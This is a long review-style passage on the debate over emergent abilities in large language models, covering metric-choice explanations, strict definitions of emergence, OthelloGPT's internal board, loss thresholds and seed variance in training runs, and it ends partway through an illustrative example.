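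Large models are also scarce, because they are expensive to train. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, so any change in performance between them appears on a graph as a single step.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to critics, Wei calls this a reasonable point in theory. He thinks the result would still be notable even if a finer series of models showed a smooth rise, because the curve would start flat and nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. Wei also answers the complaint that jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. He redrew GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there.

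### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two worked examples, then asked them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, scoring by exact match produced the familiar jump, while scoring the same answers by edit distance showed gradual improvement with model size. When they generated more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

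This is the paper's most direct evidence, because the answers stayed the same and only the marking changed. The formula assumes that errors in different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. The predicted decline with length appeared anyway, which suggests that the formula is a fair approximation.

Outsiders had no access to several of the other models in the catalogue, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results for their second test. If an ability really appears suddenly, the jump should show up under any reasonable measure. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred measures. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 per cent of the BIG-Bench cases appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice marking.

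The 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests used those two measures. If nine in ten did, one would expect about nine in ten of the jumps to appear under them, whatever the cause. Comparing different measures on the same task is more informative. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and Schaeffer and colleagues take the absence of jumps under the other measures as support for their view.

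*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* compared multiple-choice scores with Brier scores for LaMDA, because BIG-Bench had released that model's outputs. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, its Brier score did not. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, however, the comparison covered only three tasks, and one of them, on Swahili and English proverbs, had not shown a jump under multiple-choice marking either.

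Some jumps may also be due to chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million). With that many, noise alone could produce a few apparent jumps.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create sudden abilities in networks that process images, because they knew of no reports of such abilities there. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once. Other networks got gradually better at recognising single handwritten characters, but seemed to improve suddenly when they had to get several right to earn a point.

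These experiments show that the way a task is scored can produce a jump by itself. The evidence that scoring produced the jumps in language models comes instead from the arithmetic and BIG-Bench results.

### Disputes over the measures

Much of the criticism concerns the measures that made the jumps disappear. According to the survey, edit distance ignores the size of a numerical error. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. Answers of 2724 and 9725 each have one wrong digit, so edit distance treats both as nearly correct and gives them the same score, although the first is out by 7,000 and the second by one.

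Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of arithmetic skill. But Schaeffer and colleagues only need to know whether the model's chance of producing the correct digits rose gradually or all at once, and counting the wrong digits is a reasonable way to find out.

The survey also objects to the graphs from the larger arithmetic test. Their vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from 10 to 100 per cent takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. On a linear axis, the largest model's accuracy would still be far higher than the others'. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the jump disappears with better statistics. But the p^L model also predicts a steep rise in accuracy, so the graphs aren't evidence against it. They show that the smaller models' scores were low rather than zero. The survey adds that the fit between the model and the data was judged only by eye, without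 error bounds or statistical tests.

The count of 5 measures out of 39 depends on what qualifies as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula from BIG-Bench that divides the total rise in the score by the typical step from one model to the next, and according to the survey, they required a result above 100. The survey gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the typical (median) step is 10, the total rise is 85 and the result is 8.5. Most people would call the last step a jump, but the result is far below 100.

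The survey suggests that results between 20 and 100 might also count, but its own example would still be excluded. The formula gives high values only to curves that are almost flat before they rise, which is close to the original definition of an emergent ability. A series that doubles from 5 to 10 to 20 is not flat. A lower cutoff would find jumps under more measures, but some of those jumps would be in curves that had already risen slightly.

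Partial credit doesn't always smooth a curve. Wei and colleagues had already tried it on three tasks in which the model writes out its answer, using measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference text, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these two measures can themselves change sharply. BLEU multiplies together the scores for matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.1. A fair test of the argument therefore needs a measure that changes roughly in proportion to the errors.

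Choosing the measure after seeing the results creates another difficulty. In the forum discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, one critic says that people chose accuracy, the natural measure, before seeing the results, but used edit distance afterwards to explain a jump away. Another participant replies that giving credit for nearly correct answers is an obvious idea. Schools may avoid it because marking takes longer and nobody can read the probabilities in a student's head. The participant also predicts that progress on most benchmarks will continue to look gradual if researchers keep using edit distance and the Brier score. The critic asks what anyone has successfully predicted with such measures so far.

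### Gradual progress and prediction

If the argument holds for a particular task, the model's probability of producing each part of the correct answer rose gradually, and the jump on the published graph came from the rule for turning those parts into a score. The jump would then not be evidence of an abrupt change inside the model, and the comparison with freezing water would lose its main support for that task.

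This conclusion does not necessarily extend to other tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly leave open whether language models can have real ones. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, attributing the mirage entirely to the choice of metric. The paper's narrower claim has held up better. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token, and Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all.

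Even if progress is gradual, it may not be possible to predict when the score will rise. In 2022, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores were no better than chance. They could not tell from the loss where the scores would start to rise. On three of the tasks, the loss itself had an "elbow" at about the point where the score began to rise.

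The other three tasks were multiple-choice, and they show how a loss can improve without affecting the score. As the models grew, the average log-probability of the correct answers rose, but so did that of the wrong answers. The two separated only at a certain model size, and the score rose at that size.

Schaeffer and Koyejo later ran into the same problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a study of five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Suppose a model gives the correct option out of four a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as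 well.

On one of the benchmarks, the probability of the correct answer closely tracked training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. Once the researchers took the wrong options into account, the share fell to about 40 per cent. Switching to the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the close relationship. This weakens the 2023 paper's description of progress under continuous measures as "smooth, continuous, predictable", since a measure can be continuous and still hard to predict.

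Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. The 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when, so the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute measure would be very valuable if it could forecast the score people care about, but when he wrote his reply he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

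### Tasks with real thresholds

A jump in scores that comes entirely from the marking may still matter, because people often judge results in the same all-or-nothing way. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is hardly more useful than −2.591, even though it is closer to 38. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, imagines an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle, which the athlete needs to know when deciding whether to enter a race, rises sharply once that height gets close to a metre.

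Barak argues that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, have this form because they consist of many steps and one mistake can ruin the rest. The formula is again p^L, with steps in place of tokens. A 100-step task has a 0.6 per cent chance of success if each step goes right 95 per cent of the time, 37 per cent at 99 per cent, and 90 per cent at 99.9 per cent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be if the model is to complete it half the time:

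number of steps = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

If a model gets each step of a task right with independent probability p, its chance of completing the whole task falls to one half at about 7 steps when p is 0.9, 69 when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues therefore take small improvements seriously, using the same arithmetic that Schaeffer and colleagues use to explain away sudden jumps in ability.

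The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues checked the first assumption by having models keep a running total. At each turn, the model looked up one number in a list and added it to the total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any working, within 15 turns even the best model was getting the whole calculation right less than half the time.

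Models became more likely to make a mistake when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and one version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. A model's chance of completing a real task can therefore be lower than p^L if errors make further errors more likely, or higher if the model can notice and correct them.

Dangerous abilities may have thresholds too. One participant in the forum discussion observes that people might be safe with an AI system that can design up to 90 per cent of a pathogen but die if it can design all of it. If so, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for risk, even if it hides gradual progress.

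The same participant still finds the 2023 paper encouraging. If an ability builds up gradually below the threshold, testers could follow it and get a warning that exact match would not give them. They would need enough test questions to tell a very low score from zero, and a measure of partial success that tracks the danger. Barak's point about long tasks makes the second requirement hard to meet, because people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. The parts of a four-digit addition problem are the digits of the answer, but there may be no way to list the parts of a task nobody has done.

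## The case that sudden jumps are not emergence at all

Krakauer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, think it is a mistake to treat a sudden jump as the mark of emergence, as both sides in the dispute over scoring do. Their strict definition of emergence requires a few summary variables that predict what the system will do. By that definition, a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient.

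### Predicting a system without its details

Their main example is a fluid. Molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of every particle, which takes six numbers per molecule, or about 2 × 10^23 numbers for a gram of water. Fluid dynamics uses a few bulk quantities that "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once these quantities are known, further detail hardly improves the prediction. This doesn't depend on any abrupt change, so a jump isn't necessary for emergence.

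A jump isn't sufficient for emergence either. A program may do nothing until its author adds the last control loop, and then work. Its performance jumps only because the last missing part is in place, and the jump doesn't provide a simpler way to describe the whole program.

By this standard, GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition would count as emergence only if researchers found a matching change inside the model. For example, the large model might calculate and use the carried digit, while the smaller ones recall memorized sums. Researchers could then use the carried digit to help predict the model's answers without tracking its 175 billion parameters.

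Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that emergence has no single accepted definition, and not all writers on complexity share theirs. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept from physics to sociology, accepts the definition of emergence in language models as the sudden appearance of an ability, and credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to a phase transition rigorous.

### The five conditions

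Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold.

| Condition | What has to happen | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Enough birds form a flock |
| Criticality | A rapid or discontinuous change produces such an organisation | Water freezes |
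| Compression | The system works from a condensed version of its input, and works better for it | Animal senses |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements for encoding regularities | Filters for spots of light in the visual system |
| Generalisation | What the system acquired for one task also solves others | Brain maps of space that also handle non-spatial data |

The first two resemble the claims in the 2022 catalogue, but both also require a new and simpler description. Krakauer and his co-authors also doubt that "scale" works like temperature in a phase transition. Temperature is a single number, whereas a larger language model has more parameters, all interacting, and often more training text.

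There is good evidence that networks that classify images form novel bases. A basis is a small set of elements whose combinations can reproduce a much larger set, as red, green and blue light can reproduce most colours. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) found that networks trained on different collections of images learned nearly the same few spatial patterns, even when the image labels were random. When they fixed these patterns in advance and let a network learn only how to combine them, it kept most of its usual performance. Krakauer and colleagues cite related work, *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), in which each layer of an image network compresses its input into far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons.

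The evidence on generalisation is more mixed. Language models can forecast the behaviour of some physical systems without special training, but several abilities that researchers called emergent later proved narrow or fragile.

### Order from simple parts and order from data

In a crystal or a gas, huge numbers of nearly identical parts follow simple rules, and their interactions produce complex order. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. Quartz, for instance, produces a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or selected it to do so. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structure from a complicated environment. Emergence is still possible in these systems. For example, evolution shaped each bird's habits, but three simple rules (keep apart, line up and stay together) are enough to explain how a flock moves.

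In a trained network, though, emergence is harder to establish. Training adjusts every parameter individually, so a pattern in the model's behaviour may be a copy of a pattern in the data. A network could match every regularity in its training text one by one and perform very well with no summary variables. Text makes the problem worse, because people have already condensed much of their knowledge of the world into it. The more of that knowledge a model can absorb ready-made, the weaker the claim that anything emerged. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to distinguish these cases, because good answers alone can't.

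If this argument is taken too far, no ability of a trained network would count as emergent, since training always plays a part. The quartz example suggests limiting the argument by asking whether training rewarded the property itself or something else.

### Double descent

If researchers enlarge a network but keep its training data fixed, its error on new data may fall, then rise, then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, noise included. Some researchers have proposed this break in the curve as a sign of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues reject the idea because linear regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics, also shows double descent under the right conditions.

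Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, also study linear regression but conclude that double descent is a real phase transition. Let α be the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples, D the variance of the noise, and r the mean square of the true parameters. If all the parameters start at zero, the error on new data after long training is

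error = D/(1 − α) for α below 1

error = r(α − 1)/α + Dα/(α − 1) for α above 1

With D and r both equal to 1, the error is 2 when α is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, 11 when it is 1.1 and 2.5 when it is 2. At exactly 1 it is infinite. (This simplified model leaves out the first descent.)

Above the threshold, there are too few examples to fix all the parameters. However long training lasts, the parameters never move from their starting values along a fraction (α − 1)/α of the directions in which they could change. With twice as many parameters as examples (α = 2), that fraction is one half. Li and Goldenfeld show that the mathematics of this permanent memory of the starting values matches that of a superconductor, in which a current persists.

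Their result weakens the argument against counting double descent as emergence. Knowledge-out emergence can arise from simple parts, and here the average error can be predicted from the ratio α, the noise and the size of the true parameters, without reference to individual parameters. Goldenfeld also co-wrote earlier work on coarse-graining that Krakauer and his co-authors cite in support of their own definition. Still, the theory explains how a regression's error rises and falls, which is very different from a language model gaining a new ability.

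Krakauer and colleagues find a study by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In an image-processing network, the peak in the error coincided with a change in the weights. Before the change, a few directions accounted for most of the variation among the weights, and the contribution of the rest fell off quickly. Afterwards, the variation followed a power law, with no typical cut-off. Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability because it combines an internal reorganisation with better performance. But they cite the study as in preparation, so readers can't check it. A change in the statistics of the weights also doesn't provide a compact description that predicts the network's answers.

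### The board inside OthelloGPT

A better-documented candidate for emergence involves no jump. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and capture a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers trained the model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

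They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with roughly 26 per cent for an untrained model. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its activity until the probe predicted a different disc on one square. The model's predicted moves then contained an average of 0.12 errors by the rules of the altered board, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

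*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a model trained on Othello moves represents the board more simply than it had seemed. The model records squares as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, and adding a vector to its activations can flip a disc in its representation of the board.

Krakauer and colleagues treat the board as a possible case of compression. One of their two reservations is that there is only weak evidence that the board causes the model's predictions, which is hard to accept given the editing experiments. A milder version of this doubt has some support. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often identifies the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board, so it must have another way to find them. But editing the board still changed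 the model's predictions in endgames.

The second reservation is that the model's representation of the board may be less compact than it seems. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, found that the model seems to work out the board from many local rules of thumb. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to belong to that player. Such rules are sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and neurons in three of the model's eight layers, singly or in groups, identified three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the model also has a single succinct algorithm. A commenter on the report added that even a compact program looks like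 a mass of unrelated checks if it runs them all at once.

This objection is about how the model works out the board, whereas the definition is about whether the board predicts the moves. The motions of individual water molecules are messy too, which is why fluid dynamics is useful. Messy lower-level rules would count against emergence only if the board left out something needed to predict the moves. It does leave out a little, because the model makes a few illegal moves that someone who knew only the board would not expect. Lin and colleagues suggest these may come from rare positions that the rules of thumb handle badly.

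Later work strengthens the case. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained small models on two games at once, such as standard Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on one game could edit the model's internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes. The models had therefore largely reused one representation instead of building two, which is evidence of both compression and generalisation. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a network trained to solve Sudoku represented the groups of cells to which the puzzle's rules apply, and experiments confirmed that it used these representations.

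The board also passes the test suggested by quartz, since training rewarded OthelloGPT for predicting moves, not for representing the board. But board games are an easy case because the researchers knew from the rules which 64 squares to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for ordinary language. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is provocative but incomplete.

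### Capability and intelligence

They also make a separate, broader claim about emergent intelligence, which they define as solving many different problems efficiently with a few general ideas. The inverse square law, for example, describes gravity, electric charge and sound. In September 2025, they wrote that language models had not shown this kind of intelligence and might surpass people only in the way calculators do. AI has since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, so the comparison with calculators is now a poor guide to what the models can do, although it is still unclear how efficiently they do it.

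In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that most human thinking would fail the same test. In one experiment, people read a military story whose solution also solved a puzzle about destroying a tumour, but only 3 of 15 solved the puzzle when not told that the story was relevant. Kilov thinks that a large enough collection of narrow experts would count as general intelligence. His argument does not affect their test for emergent capabilities.

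### Emergence as what nobody can derive

The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also rejects definitions based on jumps but concludes that the abilities are emergent. If researchers had only ever built large models, the abilities would be the same, but nobody could say at what size they had appeared, so appearing at a certain size can't be what makes them emergent. Havlík considers them emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from its neurons, even though each neuron does only simple arithmetic. On this view, researchers can find out what a network will be able to do only by training it.

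Part of his evidence is that training is extremely sensitive to its starting weights. Changing one by about 10^−10 can affect the result as much as replacing them all with new random ones.

The two definitions are almost opposites, since one requires that we can predict the system's behavior at the level of the whole, and the other that we can't derive it from the parts. Havlík's is much easier to satisfy. Probably every ability of every large network qualifies, so it has the same weakness as the loosest sense of "emergence". The sensitivity of training may even support the stricter definition. Guth and Ménard note that image networks reliably perform well whatever their random starting weights. If the weights differ from run to run but the performance doesn't, the exact weights are the kind of detail that a good summary could leave out.

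### Risk without emergence

A jump that is not emergence in the strict sense is no less worrying, because it would come with no more warning. CSET's explainer, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. Defenders would have equally little time whether the network had reorganised itself or acquired the last missing piece of a program. Kilov's collection of narrow experts could also be just as dangerous in the fields it covered.

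The strict definition is more useful for deciding how to control an ability once it exists. If a few internal variables predict a dangerous ability, developers can monitor or alter them, much as researchers edited OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board. If the ability consists of thousands of separate rules, developers may have to find them one by one. Strict emergence could therefore make a dangerous ability easier to manage, whereas in policy debates the word usually implies the opposite. It could also make safety tests on smaller models less reliable, because the variables that predict a small model's behaviour may not predict a larger model's after its internal structure reorganises.

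## Do the jumps survive continuous measures and repeated training runs?

Most graphs in the dispute over scoring show one training run for each model size, scored by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Researchers have since tested the jumps by scoring the same models with a continuous metric, such as the Brier score, and by training the same model many times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights.

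If a jump comes only from the scoring, a continuous metric should remove it, and repeated training runs at one model size should score about the same, with some scatter. If instead models above a certain size have an ability that smaller ones cannot have, the jump should remain, and repeated runs should all fail below that size and all succeed above it.

Neither prediction has held up completely. Some jumps survive continuous metrics, but on several tasks, models that differ only in their random seed end up with very different abilities.

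### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training loss is the loss on the general text a model learns from before any specialised training. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and gave the checkpoints 12 tests. Models of different sizes got about the same scores when their loss was the same. The scores of another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, fell on largely the same curves.

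On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. On these, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to rise. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.11.

To test whether the scoring caused the jumps, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which stayed flat and then began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did.

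The Brier score was harder to interpret because it was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues add up the squared errors for all four options, so lower scores are better. A model that always chooses A with certainty scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, which is much better, although neither model's answers depend on the question. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and the models achieved this only after passing the threshold.

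They make the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the jumps in the LaMDA results vanished under the Brier score. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models may have been in how those models guessed. The objection is plausible but not certain, because they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the Brier score.

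After the metric was changed, the curve still bent but no longer jumped. Scores remained flat up to the threshold, then climbed gradually as the loss fell. Wei sees that flat stretch as the source of the unpredictability.

### Defining emergence by loss instead of size

Du and colleagues propose a new definition. An ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. If L is the loss and η the threshold, then

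score above chance = f(L) if L is below η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. The idea had a precedent, since Wei and colleagues had already plotted MMLU scores against perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, as well as against size and compute.

The definition explains why the critical size differs between model families. For a fixed amount of training text, the scaling law reduces to a floor F plus a term for the number of parameters N:

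loss = F + (c/N)^k

Setting the loss equal to η gives the critical size:

N = c/(η − F)^(1/k)

If η is 2.2, F is 1.7 and k is 0.2, using more training text to lower F to 1.6 reduces the critical size by about 60 per cent. This is consistent with LLaMA-13B's results. Meta trained it on more and better-filtered text than GPT-3, and it beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters.

A fixed loss threshold would let a regulator watch one number instead of guessing at a model size, but there are several reasons to doubt that one exists.

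Du and colleagues point out that loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in one laboratory is not comparable to 2.2 in another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured how much this matters in more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the training text substantially shifted the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on test answers. Changing the model's size had almost no effect on that relation, and even a very different network design had little. Lourie and colleagues call the relation "perplexity-capability correspondence" and note that it holds only while the training data stay fixed.

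Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) give a clearer counterexample in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They took Llama 2, which had been trained almost entirely on English, and continued its training on Basque, either alone or with 20 per cent English mixed in.

| Model and training text | Perplexity on Basque (lower is better) | Accuracy on Basque tests |
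|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% |
| 13 billion parameters, Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% |
| 13 billion parameters, Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% |

The 13-billion-parameter model trained only on Basque was very slightly better at predicting Basque text, but scored seven points lower on the tests. In the smaller model, accuracy rose suddenly by eight points early in training when the text included English, but never rose sharply when it did not. Without English, the model almost immediately lost its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This damage was visible in the probabilities the model gave to the answer options long before the two versions' accuracy diverged, but it was not visible in the loss on Basque text. A continuous metric can therefore give an early warning if it measures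 the relevant ability.

### Knowledge and the multiple-choice format

The question format matters as much as the metric. MMLU normally lists four answers, and the model picks one by letter. The alternative "cloze" format omits the list, and the researchers check which answer the model gives the highest probability of following the question.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Performance still improved sharply between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP when they used the standard format and the Brier score, but it improved more smoothly when they used the cloze format, even when they measured plain accuracy. If the metric fully explained the jump, one would expect the opposite.

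They also trained older models on questions from other multiple-choice tests. Before this training, models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 10^22 FLOP. After training on 64,000 questions, they did so at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the compute. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 63 per cent. The small models had evidently already learned some of the answers but could not give them in the required form.

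Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found the same gap. Their 7-billion-parameter models scored 26 per cent on standard MMLU, which is about chance, but 37 per cent in the cloze format. When they trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its score on standard MMLU jumped at around 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a continuous metric.

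The jump on MMLU seems to be a real change in the model, but a narrower one than it looked in 2022. The models probably gained knowledge gradually and learned to handle lettered options more suddenly. Practice changed where the jump began so much that neither a compute threshold nor a loss threshold can be a fixed property of the task.

Models may sometimes acquire knowledge abruptly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. How well the models learned the biographies changed sharply at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. Both transitions were visible in the loss, which is a continuous measure.

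### Failed and successful runs

All these comparisons rely on one or a few runs per model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Copies of the same size had the same data and settings and differed only in their random seed.

They used two tasks. In one, the network had to count from one number to another, and 250 copies at each size trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers. In the other, it had to add long numbers, writing the answer backwards with markers to help it keep its place, and 200 copies at each size trained on numbers of up to 35 digits. The tests used sequences of 60 numbers for counting and 40-digit numbers for addition, so a network could pass only if it had learned a method that carried over to problems longer than any in training.

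At many sizes the results formed a bimodal distribution, with one cluster of runs that mostly failed and another that mostly succeeded. The shape of a conventional graph, with one run per size, could therefore vary widely by chance. On the counting task, runs with seed 93 produced a sudden jump as the networks grew, while runs with seed 205 produced a nearly straight line. The starting weights of a small network have no meaningful relation to those of a larger one with the same seed, so each graph is in effect a series of independent draws.

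Zhao and colleagues then looked at how scores on the addition task changed with network size. The most common score jumped at a certain size. But the share of runs that got more than 20 per cent of the answers right rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs, except for an abrupt change when the networks went from two layers to three.

Exact match could have created the two clusters. To check, Zhao and colleagues took the loss on the worst token in each sequence and averaged it over all the sequences:

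error = average over sequences of (largest loss on any token)

The worst-token loss changes continuously with the model's probabilities. It uses the worst token because the average hides rare mistakes. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 at 39 of 40 positions and 0.01 at the other. Its average loss is about 0.12, nearly the same as that of a model that gives 0.88 everywhere. The worst loss is about 4.6 for the first model and 0.13 for the second.

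The addition and counting runs still split into two clusters under this score, although the counting failures were more spread out. A sceptic could object that scoring only the worst token keeps some of the harshness of exact match. That objection does not apply to the experiments on a larger model, which used the ordinary loss.

### The experiment with Qwen2.5

Training a language model from scratch 80 times is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two trained models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, which damaged the models' abilities, and then resumed training on mixtures of news text and MMLU-style questions. They did this with 80 sets of random weights for each mixture.

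With 5 per cent MMLU data, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing, because they didn't produce a valid answer. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two clusters. One stayed near zero, and the other scored 25 per cent or more, so its members had at least learned to answer in the right form. Above 20 per cent, every copy scored around or above the guessing level.

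The larger model's runs split in the same way, but at lower shares of MMLU data, which were tested with a smaller set of 20 runs per mixture. With 10 per cent MMLU data, all its copies scored around or above 25 per cent, with no failed cluster.

The smaller model's loss on MMLU at 10 per cent was also bimodal, so the clusters did not come from the pass mark. In a statistical test, the probability of seeing so clear a split if there were only one cluster was below 0.001. In some cases, poor models that all had accuracy near zero fell into separate groups when measured by loss.

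The distribution of training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, even though the copies split into two groups on the ability. This fits poorly with the definition proposed by Du and colleagues, in which training loss determines whether a model has an ability.

A third set of experiments, on English grammar, found that larger networks do not always do better. The networks had to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary ("does") to the front, while a cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first ("doesn't"). Both rules fitted the training questions. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70 per cent, applying neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they always applied the cruder rule.

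### How a gradual change produces a jump

To see how the clusters affect a graph, suppose that a successful run scores 90 per cent on a test, a failed run scores 10 per cent, and the chance of success rises steadily over four model sizes.

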